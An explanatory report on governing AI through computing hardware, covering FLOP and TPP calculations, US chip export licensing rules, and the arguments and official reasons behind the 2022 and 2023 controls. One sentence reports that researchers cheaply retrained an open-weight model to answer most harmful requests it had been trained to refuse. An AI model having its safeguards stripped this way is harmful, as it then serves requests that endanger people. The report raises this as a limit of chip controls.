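# Controlling AI through chips when model know-how spreads freely

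## What AI models are made from and how chip exports are licensed

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development through its hardware. "Compute" means both the computing power used to train or run AI models and the chips and data centers that supply it. Governments have practised compute governance mainly through export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Some laws also place duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of compute to train. Many supporters of these measures argue that chips are the only lasting point of control because algorithms and trained models spread too easily to contain.

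### The inputs and the weights

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. For a chatbot, the data is mostly text from the internet, along with examples that paid workers write or grade. The algorithms are the code that specifies the model's design and how to train it. Compute, or computing power, carries out the training on the data. Skilled people produce all of these inputs and run the training, and they sometimes matter more than the amount of data or compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that inventing the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's chatbots, took no more data or compute than researchers already had.

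Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called model weights, or parameters. A neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. The network predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. After enough text, the weights contain whatever the model can do. They are stored as an ordinary computer file. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

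"Know-how" will stand for the algorithms, the training methods and the trained weights together, as distinct from the hardware.

Running a finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. A model is trained once, apart from later adjustments, but inference happens every time someone uses it, often on many copies at once. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own or rented machines, and users send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. People who download them avoid the cost of training and can modify the model as they like, but they still need chips to run it.

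### Counting training compute

Engineers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For a language model the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. The network first multiplies once by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is 2 operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations, which adds another 4.

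Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula covers only the main training run. It leaves out experiments, failed runs and the later rounds of training that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula includes only the active parameters.

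Inference needs only the forward pass, so the invented model spends about 2 × 10^11 FLOP on each token it reads or writes. Inference would match the compute used in training after 30 trillion tokens. Ten million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would reach that total in 300 days. The balance between training and inference therefore depends on how many people use a model and how much text each request takes.

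### Chips, memory and links

In this report, an AI chip is a high-end data-center processor that can do many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first made to draw images for video games. Nvidia, the largest supplier, accounted for 67 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, Google for 18 percent and Amazon for 11 percent, according to Stanford figures cited in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

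Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has become a common yardstick. Its peak rate is about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (numbers stored as 16 binary digits). At that rate, one H100 would need 192 years to train the invented model. Developers therefore join chips into a cluster, which Sastry and colleagues define as any amount of compute that works as a single system, usually inside one large data center. Ten thousand H100s running at a realistic 40 percent of their peak would train the model in about two and a half weeks.

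Chips fall short of their peak largely because of memory and communication. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes in the fast memory beside its processor. The invented model's weights need 200 gigabytes, so running it takes at least three chips. Training takes more memory because the program must also store the pending correction to each weight and a history of past corrections. A common arrangement needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes for this model, which fills 20 chips before they process any text.

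Memory speed matters as much as memory size. To write one token, the chips have to read every weight from memory. Three H100s can together read about 10 terabytes a second, so they can read the 200 gigabytes of weights about 50 times a second and write 50 tokens a second for a single user. Their arithmetic units could handle nearly 15,000 tokens a second. Operators close part of the gap by serving many users at once, because the chips can then use each read of the weights for all of them. Even so, a chip with the same arithmetic speed and faster memory is often better for inference.

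The links between chips have a similar effect on training. When thousands of chips each work through a different batch of text, they must pool their corrections after every step, which for the invented model means 200 gigabytes or more of data. Some or all of the arithmetic units may sit idle during this exchange, so ten thousand chips with slow links can train a model more slowly than a much smaller number with fast links.

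### Total processing performance

The US agency that writes and enforces export controls is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. It grades chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the official list entry for AI chips, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints in full:

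TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Manufacturers conventionally count that step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The speed on a manufacturer's datasheet already includes this doubling, so in practice one can multiply that speed by the bit length.

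The H100's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, assuming a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. BIS counts the rate without sparsity, which is half as high, at 989.5 trillion. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. When a chip's TPP varies with bit length, BIS uses the highest value.

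A data-center chip falls into the most tightly controlled category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. A lower category covers somewhat weaker data-center chips. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the research institute RAND, said on ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the controls essentially cover Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, and anything above it. This fits the 4,800 threshold, since the A100's TPP is 4,992. Most chips for gaming computers fall outside both categories, because neither covers a chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and that its maker did not design or market for data centers.

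TPP, which measures how fast a chip can compute, is easy to confuse with FLOP, which measures the total computation that goes into a model. One chip running for a thousand days delivers the same FLOP as a thousand such chips running for one day. Export controls use TPP, while laws that regulate models by compute threshold use FLOP.

TPP also leaves out memory and the links between chips. Nvidia's H200 has exactly the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. BIS has addressed memory through separate provisions. The list entry also covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, as a separate product, and a January 2026 rule limits memory speed as well as TPP.

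### How an export license works

An export license is the government's permission for a particular transaction. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues under a 2018 act of Congress, determine when a seller needs one. The seller looks up the product on the Commerce Control List, which lists AI chips under code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Each entry gives the reasons for control and the destinations for which the product needs a license. Sometimes the buyer or the intended use triggers the requirement instead. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that may receive certain goods only under license, whatever country they are in. The rules cover the first shipment out of the United States, later shipments from one foreign country to another ("reexports") and transfers within a foreign country.

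BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way. Chip exports to a number of countries outside D:5 also need licenses, because Washington worries more about chips being diverted elsewhere from there. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the total at about 45 since November 2026, when BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

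Officials can still approve an export that requires a license, and the outcome depends largely on how they review the application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it, while under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they find a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts without a default. For AI chips, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied a presumption of denial to D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval to most other destinations that needed a license. It also applied the presumption of denial to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, so a Chinese firm taking delivery in Dubai faced the same presumption.

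For China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips to case-by-case review. It covers chips, such as the H200, that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second and were already on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample, and the Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because it thought companies would be more likely to apply without a presumption of denial.

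BIS generally licenses no more chips than the number on the applicant's purchase order. The applicant must submit that order and state the total TPP of the shipment, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations.

US chip export rules would matter little if they covered only goods made in America, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the most advanced of them. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an advanced chip made abroad comes under US jurisdiction if it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, meaning that someone used that technology or software directly to produce it. It also comes under US jurisdiction if the factory that made it, or any major component of that factory, is such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. It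 counts even if a foreign company built it, as long as it derives from the specified US technology or software.

The second branch applies widely because chip factories depend on American tools. American Action Forum notes that three of the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment are American: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. It would be hard to find a factory outside China that makes advanced chips without any of their machines or others that draw on US technology. The original version for advanced chips applied only if the seller also knew the goods were bound for China or Macau. BIS added destinations in 2023, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the current rule as worldwide. A covered chip stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a server.

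Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to ship servers containing H100s to a cloud company in Beijing. The chips have never been in the United States, but the foreign direct product rule brings them under the regulations. China is in Group D:5, so the sale needs a license. The easier review policy of January 2026 covers only exports from the United States, so this application faces a presumption of denial. An American distributor shipping H100s from Texas to the same customer could ask for case-by-case review. If the Taiwanese firm sent the servers to the cloud company's subsidiary in Germany, it would still need a license and face a presumption of denial, because the parent is in Beijing.

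A German carmaker could normally buy the same servers without a license. Since November 2026, however, a seller has needed a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center that gives companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H100s. This applies even if none of the chips go to China.

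## The argument and its premises

The case for governing AI through chips has four premises:

1. Algorithms and model weights spread quickly, and nobody can recall them once they are out.
2. Advanced capability still takes large amounts of compute.
3. Governments can withhold chips from those they want to hold back.
4. All of this will stay true for long enough to matter.

If the premises hold, compute is the lever to use.

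The argument depends on each premise for a different reason. If know-how did not spread, a government could guard it without restricting the chip trade. If advanced models took little compute, a ban on chip sales would cost the seller money and achieve almost nothing. If these conditions lasted only a year or two, the lost sales and the rival's new determination to make its own chips could easily outweigh the gain.

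Critics often accept one premise and dispute another. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts the evidence that US controls limit the compute of Chinese companies. But it objects that the controls did not stop DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from releasing a highly competitive open-weight model far more cheaply than its American rivals. It attributes that result to better memory management and synthetic data (computer-generated training material) rather than the most advanced chips. This objection is about how much compute a good model needs, not whether governments can withhold chips.

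Some supporters conclude that controlling compute is the only lasting way to control AI. For that to be true, know-how has to leak almost completely, and every other approach has to fail, including better security at AI companies and rules on how people use finished models. Others draw the weaker conclusion that controlling compute is the best option available. This can hold even if the premises are only partly true, because compute only has to be easier to control than the alternatives. However, the best available option may still work poorly.

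Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, came close to the strong conclusion in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. China has talented engineers, power and capital, he said, so "it's just about the hardware, and it's for this window." He treats hardware as the only means of control but does not claim that it will remain one. American Action Forum is more cautious and describes compute as one of the few inputs in which China lacks an advantage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen if current technical trends hold and the controls increasingly hinder China (CNAS 2025).

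### Where the argument came from

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Hwang (2018) complained that most accounts of AI treated computing power as a mere trigger for progress. He argued that hardware comes from more centralized producers than software and data do, and is easier to monitor and harder to hide from regulators. He also saw researchers replacing data with compute. A program can learn a game by playing against itself, and a robot can practise in a simulated room, so both need fewer real examples and more computation.

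Hwang raised the efficiency objection when he first made the argument. He did not expect chips to remain a means of control forever, because methods that learn from a handful of examples might reduce the need for compute. He also thought that dependence on scarce hardware would push people to find such methods.

The policy world took its vocabulary for AI from *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which Ben Buchanan wrote in 2020 for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The triad is data, algorithms and computing power. Computer scientists had long divided their subject this way, and Buchanan offered the division to policymakers as a guide to what they could influence. His example was GPT-3, an OpenAI text generator with 175 billion parameters. Engineers collected almost a trillion words for it and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes of text.

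The triad itself does not favor compute over data or algorithms. Buchanan argued for that priority in a *Foreign Affairs* article the same summer, urging Washington to focus on computing power instead of data. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he recalled that the scaling laws had convinced him.

A scaling law is a measured regularity: as developers add compute, a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. OpenAI researchers published the best-known version in 2020. When the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data well,

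loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

where "loss" is the measure of prediction error. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Later researchers found a curve of a different shape but still strong returns to scale, as Sastry and colleagues note. They add that the laws predict a model's error in training much better than its success at any particular task. The laws are therefore good evidence that leading developers will gain from buying more compute, and weaker evidence about how much a rival needs for a given ability.

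Developers kept buying chips. The training compute of notable models doubled roughly every six months between 2010 and 2023, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, with larger budgets making up the difference. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the number of GPUs used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that training a single frontier model could take millions of chips by 2030.

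Other proposals concerned the machines that make chips. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, another CSET paper, Saif Khan proposed export controls on chokepoints, with the first goal of slowing chip factory construction. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body under the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, urged Congress to tighten such chokepoints, according to a Reuters story in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. The commission wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each to adopt a presumption of denial for exports of advanced chipmaking tools to China. Silicon UK's *US To Squeeze Chip Choke Points To Thwart China Ambitions* reported that the commission also wanted to make official policy of regulators' long-standing practice of keeping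 China's chip industry two generations behind.

The two lines met in the Biden White House, where Buchanan, Khan and Chhabra all worked from 2021. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, their colleague Chris McGuire described the group's theory that the scaling laws would hold and computing power would become much more important. Buchanan admits that nobody could prove this in 2021. He says the best defense of the policy is that it buys time, and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points".

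### Four properties of compute

Sastry and 18 co-authors published the fullest statement of the argument in February 2024, 16 months after the first controls on AI chips. They name four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

The first is detectability. Training clusters use a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Such a building needs permits and a large power connection, and it is often visible in satellite images. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, though probably at much greater cost. Finding a data center also does not reveal what its chips are computing, and most large data centers mainly do work unrelated to AI.

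A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever has a chip can disconnect everyone else, and a chip doing one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time. But once people have downloaded a published algorithm, they can pass on copies at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't stop them. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method.

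Quantifiability is how easily something can be measured in numbers. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections to other chips. They have no comparable measure of a researcher's skill. Citation counts, for example, favor older scientists and vary from field to field.

The last property is the concentrated supply chain. The paper rates each ingredient of AI, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on all four:

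| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Trained models score "medium" on excludability, higher than algorithms. A developer can keep weights on its own machines, although hackers or insiders may steal them. The claim that know-how spreads freely is therefore much more likely to hold for published work than for company secrets. Sastry and colleagues expected leading companies to publish less about their algorithms.

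### Who makes the chips

The premise that governments can withhold chips depends mostly on how few companies can make them. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design the chips that provide nearly all of the world's AI compute, but all three depend on TSMC to manufacture their leading chips, so competition between designers has done little to spread out the manufacturing.

Factories build chips on thin silicon disks called wafers. According to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, which add and remove material to form complex patterns of wires and circuits on the wafer. Very few companies can do this at the smallest scale. In 2020, the latest year for which Sastry and colleagues give a figure, TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips (the generations the industry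 labels 10 nanometers and below), and Samsung had the rest.

The hardest chipmaking machine to replace is the lithography machine, which prints patterns by shining light through or off a patterned plate onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the best older machines. Developing them took decades and billions of dollars. A factory can print some equally fine patterns with older machines by exposing the wafer several times, but this is much less efficient.

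Two further steps turn the processor into a usable AI chip. The first is making high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips with wires running vertically through the stack. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In the second step, a packaging plant mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on a common base, with very short connections between them. TSMC does most of this advanced packaging too.

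The companies are few, but not all of them are American. According to American Action Forum, the United States accounted for 41 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024, while Europe and Japan accounted for 24 percent each. Washington can restrict some foreign production through the foreign direct product rule, but it needs its allies' cooperation for the rest. Chip production is also more concentrated than resale. After a distributor sells a chip, it can change hands many times in a market with far more participants. David Feith, who supports the controls, conceded in 2026 that recent cases of smuggling and loopholes suggest that large amounts of the best American AI technology have reached China.

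### Three uses of control over compute

Withholding chips is only one way a government could use its control over compute. Sastry and colleagues group the possible uses into visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI and how. A government could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute. It could also keep a registry that tracks each AI chip from the factory through every resale. A more ambitious option is for chips to keep encrypted logs, which a developer could use to prove to an inspector what it had trained without handing over its code or data.

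Allocation means changing who gets compute. Export controls do this by taking chips away from some countries, and public supercomputers do it by giving university researchers machine time they could not afford. One of the bolder ideas is a reserve that would buy most new AI chips at market price and release them gradually to speed AI up or slow it down, a bit like a central bank adjusting the money supply. The paper also warns that such a reserve might give its operators too much power.

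Enforcement means stopping or punishing those who break the rules. A cloud company can cut off a customer today. In future, chipmakers might limit how fast a chip communicates with chips outside an approved group, so that buyers could not assemble thousands of them into a training cluster. They might also build in a license that expires unless a regulator renews it, or a lock that opens only when several parties approve a training run, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. The paper calls these devices highly speculative, and its authors disagree about which proposals would be desirable.

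### Denying compute and measuring it

Export controls restrict access to compute, whereas compute thresholds impose legal duties based on how much compute was used to train a model. The law uses that amount as a rough sign of how capable, and so how risky, the model may be. A developer whose model crosses a threshold must report it, test it or meet some other duty, but keeps its chips and can then carry on.

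Denial and thresholds fail for different reasons. Denial fails if the target can smuggle, rent or make enough chips. A threshold fails if developers hide what they have trained, or if training compute stops being a good guide to capability. Smuggled H100s in China weaken US export policy but have little bearing on a Californian company's duty to report. A new training method that halves the compute needed for some ability immediately weakens a threshold, because capable models now fall below it. Its effect on denial is harder to judge, since the country with more chips can use the method too.

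Regulators can also use what they know about a company's chips to estimate the most computation it could have used to train a model. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so a company with no other compute could not plausibly have trained a model that required that much computation.

### If the weights are free

The first premise is in tension with the purpose of denying chips. If know-how spreads freely, a country denied chips may be unable to train the best models itself, but it can wait for someone else to train one and download the result. The more freely weights circulate, the less denial achieves.

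If developers can instead keep their weights secret, denying a country chips becomes more effective, because without access to those weights it has to train its own models. But governments can then protect weights as well as chips, so compute is no longer the only means of control. The strong conclusion is therefore doubtful in both cases, while the weak one still stands provided that chips remain easier to guard than files.

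Some proposals would control both chips and model weights. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a strategy of denial that would require licenses for frontier model weights, GPUs and large clusters, so that the United States and its partners keep physical control of what others would need to develop and deploy the most advanced systems.

The problem is smaller for Sastry and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with dangerous models, whoever trains them. A single copy of a model may run on a few dozen chips, and thieves may take the weights even if the developer never releases them, so a regulator has little hope of finding every copy. They conclude that governments should also supervise training, before there is anything to copy. On this view, the ease of copying is a reason to govern compute. But the supervision has to cover every developer who could train such a model, because one that escapes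 it can release the weights to everybody. Export controls don't do this, because they leave American companies free to train and publish what they like.

Supporters of denial usually reply that running a model for millions of users takes many chips, so the country with more chips gets more use out of the same weights.

### The limits that its supporters concede

Sastry and colleagues do not claim that controlling compute is enough. They expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for any fixed level of capability, and they expect compute itself to get cheaper. The compute needed to build the best model of the day will still rise as long as scaling keeps improving models. Controls on compute can therefore still help stop a rival from pulling ahead, even as older abilities become cheap. But if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, more people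 will be able to afford it every year.

Better methods of splitting a training run between several data centers would also make large runs harder to spot. Some powerful models took little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a two-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. Controls aimed at huge general-purpose models would miss a dangerous specialized model of that size.

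The controls also don't reach people who modify a finished model. With $200 and a single GPU, researchers retrained Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer the great majority of harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. No plausible chip policy would prevent such people from getting one GPU. Sastry and colleagues accept that small-scale uses call for other measures.

They also take the risks of compute governance seriously. Reports on who is computing what could expose private or commercial information, and officials who control a scarce resource could abuse that power. Their main safeguard is to exempt consumer hardware. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so rules for them need not affect ordinary computing. But they warn that the distinction between data-center and consumer chips may become less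 clear if people learn to train large models on gaming chips.

The last concession is that denying chips to buyers can, over time, erode the advantage that makes denial possible. Buyers who cannot get the best chips have reason to smuggle them, rent them, combine larger numbers of weaker ones or build a supply chain without American technology. CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) makes a related complaint that the US controls apply to harmless commercial buyers in China along with everyone else. American chip companies may lose their dominance of the market because of such broad restrictions, and Washington's leverage depends on that dominance. The speed of the erosion depends largely on how many good AI chips China can make for itself.

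## The stated reasons for the 2022 and 2023 chip controls

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for export controls in a speech on September 16, 2022. Three weeks later BIS issued the first general controls on AI chips, and it revised them in October 2023. The agency published a long explanation with each rule, and in the second it also answered public comments on the first. In these texts officials mostly described what China's armed forces and police could do with more computing power, and wrote far less about why a government should restrict chips rather than algorithms or models.

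### Sullivan's speech

Washington had long sought to keep China a couple of generations behind, so what China could buy improved as the best chips did. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, called this a "sliding scale" and said it no longer suited the strategic environment. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

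In practice, the difference is whether the limit rises as chips improve. The total processing performance (TPP) threshold of 4,800 that BIS set that October is fixed. Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, is just over it. The B200 of 2024 has a TPP of about 36,000, more than seven times the threshold. Unless BIS raises the threshold, the gap between what American and Chinese companies can freely buy grows with each new generation of chips.

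Sullivan cared about computing mainly because it improves so much else. He called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" and said that advances in hardware, algorithms and large datasets were producing discoveries in almost every scientific field and helping to modernize militaries. Hardware, algorithms and data are also the three inputs in Buchanan's triad, but Sullivan did not claim that hardware was the easiest to control. He also wanted to attract foreign scientists, screen foreign investment and protect American inventions from theft, so his strategy tried to hold on to know-how as well as chips.

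He was encouraged by the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, which he said had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could hurt an adversary and, over time, weaken it on the battlefield. Russia is a poor guide to China, though, because Russia has only a small chip industry and its army was short of ordinary chips rather than the kind that trains AI models.

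### The reasons in the 2022 rule

In the rule of October 7, 2022, BIS wrote that China was already using advanced computing to modernize its military. It said that such computers improved the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics, and of the autonomous systems used in radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China also used them for the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also objected that the Chinese authorities were using AI to monitor and track citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

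The most specific evidence concerned supercomputers. The National University of Defense Technology had built two of them, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, with American processors, and US officials believed that China used them in nuclear weapons work. BIS also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including seven supercomputing centers and several companies known for face or speech recognition, such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS gave no comparable example of a particular weapon or command system that depended on AI, though it noted that China had announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

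These reasons all concern soldiers, weapons designers and police, yet the rule restricted sales to every buyer in China. BIS justified this by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing the barriers between civilian research, commerce and the defense industry. The agency argued that this policy makes it harder for American sellers to tell which goods will serve a military purpose. Much of the case for a blanket restriction depends on this claim, because if sellers could reliably separate civilian from military customers, the Entity List and the older rules on military buyers might have been enough.

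The emphasis on weapons of mass destruction may partly reflect the law. BIS wanted to stop Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when the goods were foreign and outside its jurisdiction. The 2018 export control act gives it power over Americans' activities related to nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and to foreign military intelligence. BIS therefore had to connect advanced chips with such activities. When a commenter questioned the connection, BIS conceded in 2023 that some of the restricted work might be unrelated to these weapons, but saw "a significant possibility" that it would be related.

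### Foundation models enter in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule. By October 2023, BIS had added "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" to its stated reasons for the controls. Developers train foundation models on very broad data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. A "dual-use" model has both civilian and military uses.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that developers train foundation models on advanced chips, and that these models can help people design and use weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. It said the models could also help commanders plan faster, and it listed unmanned combat systems, target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks as other possible uses. BIS cited a US intelligence assessment as evidence that China aims to surpass the US military. It gave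 no example of a foundation model that had already helped in any of these ways.

In 2022 BIS was mostly concerned with what the computers themselves could do, such as simulating a nuclear explosion or searching camera footage, but in 2023 it was also concerned with the models they could be used to train. This made commercial AI companies more central to the policy, because a model that a company trains for paying customers might also be useful to an army.

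It also made the policy more vulnerable to the spread of know-how. Simulating a nuclear explosion requires the computer itself, but anyone with enough chips to run a foundation model can use one whose weights are public. BIS did not discuss that possibility in its stated reasons.

### How much of the chokepoint argument was official

The best-known account of the first rule as a chokepoint strategy came from outside government. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published on October 11, 2022, CSIS analyst Gregory Allen described four chokepoints: finished AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking machines, and the components of those machines. In his reading, China will try to make the chips if it cannot buy them, so Washington also has to restrict the tools, and then the parts China might use to build its own tools.

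Parts of the chokepoint argument appear in official texts. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes BIS's announcement that it wanted to restrict China's "ability to both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips". In the rule itself, BIS described production of such chips in China as contrary to American security. Neither Sullivan's speech nor BIS's 2022 statement of reasons contains the word "chokepoint", which Khan and others at CSET had used before Allen.

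In 2023 BIS came closer still to stating the chokepoint idea. Replying to a comment that the controls had helped Chinese suppliers, it said it had meant to restrict "key gateway items" that Chinese companies need and that China does not make. BIS also defended imposing the first rule immediately. It said that with six months' notice, Chinese buyers could have bought key chipmaking equipment and stockpiled parts for supercomputers. Stockpiling would matter much less if China could easily replace the goods.

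The official texts contain no comparison between chips and know-how, and no claim that algorithms and weights spread too freely to control. The evidence that officials thought in these terms comes mostly from Buchanan, Chhabra and McGuire, who described their reasoning in interviews years later. Their memories of a disputed policy deserve some caution, though Buchanan's match what he published in 2020, before he joined the administration.

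The regulations treat know-how differently from chips. American export rules generally exempt published information and the results of fundamental research. University researchers worried that the 2022 restriction on helping Chinese chip factories would apply to them, and in 2023 BIS wrote the exemption into that restriction. An American professor can publish a better way to train a model for Chinese engineers to read, but a company needs a license to sell them the chips to try it on.

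The government mainly cited the harm China could do with computing power. It also said, in scattered places, that China depended on foreign suppliers for that power. The claim that computing power is the best or only point of control came from analysts and from officials speaking elsewhere.

### The two tests for chips

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it met both of two criteria. Its processing speed had to reach 4,800 on essentially the measure that BIS later defined more precisely and named TPP. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with chips other than its working memory.

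BIS gave no explicit reason for the link criterion, but its effect is fairly clear. Training clusters need fast links, whereas a gaming card mostly works alone, so a test of both link speed and computing speed catches chips that suit big clusters and exempts most others. The thresholds also closely match the A100, whose links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS's example of a chip at the limit does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and the A100 does 312 trillion.

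Nvidia responded by introducing chips with slower links for China, the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in March 2023. They matched the A100 and H100 in processing speed on AI work, but their main links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. The rule also counted the ordinary connection to the rest of the server, but both chips still stayed under 600 gigabytes a second in total. Because the rule also covered any chip that a user could reprogram to reach 600, Nvidia had to make the lower speed permanent.

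How much performance a buyer lost by using an H800 instead of an H100 depended on the workload. The H100's links run at 900 gigabytes a second, and when data exchange is the bottleneck, the H800 takes 2.25 times as long to exchange the same data. The loss is much smaller when a model fits on a few chips or engineers overlap calculation with data exchange. In 2023 BIS acknowledged that chips not covered by the first rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

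The 2023 rule therefore dropped the link criterion. BIS wrote in one reply to a commenter in the same document that it was keeping the criterion, but the new thresholds do not include it. Since then, the top category has covered data-center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP per square millimeter) of at least 5.92.

BIS added density because buyers could otherwise have avoided the TPP limit by buying more, smaller chips. If a designer cut the 826-square-millimeter A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the limit of 4,800, and the three together would do the work of one A100. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be about 6.0, and it would still need a license.

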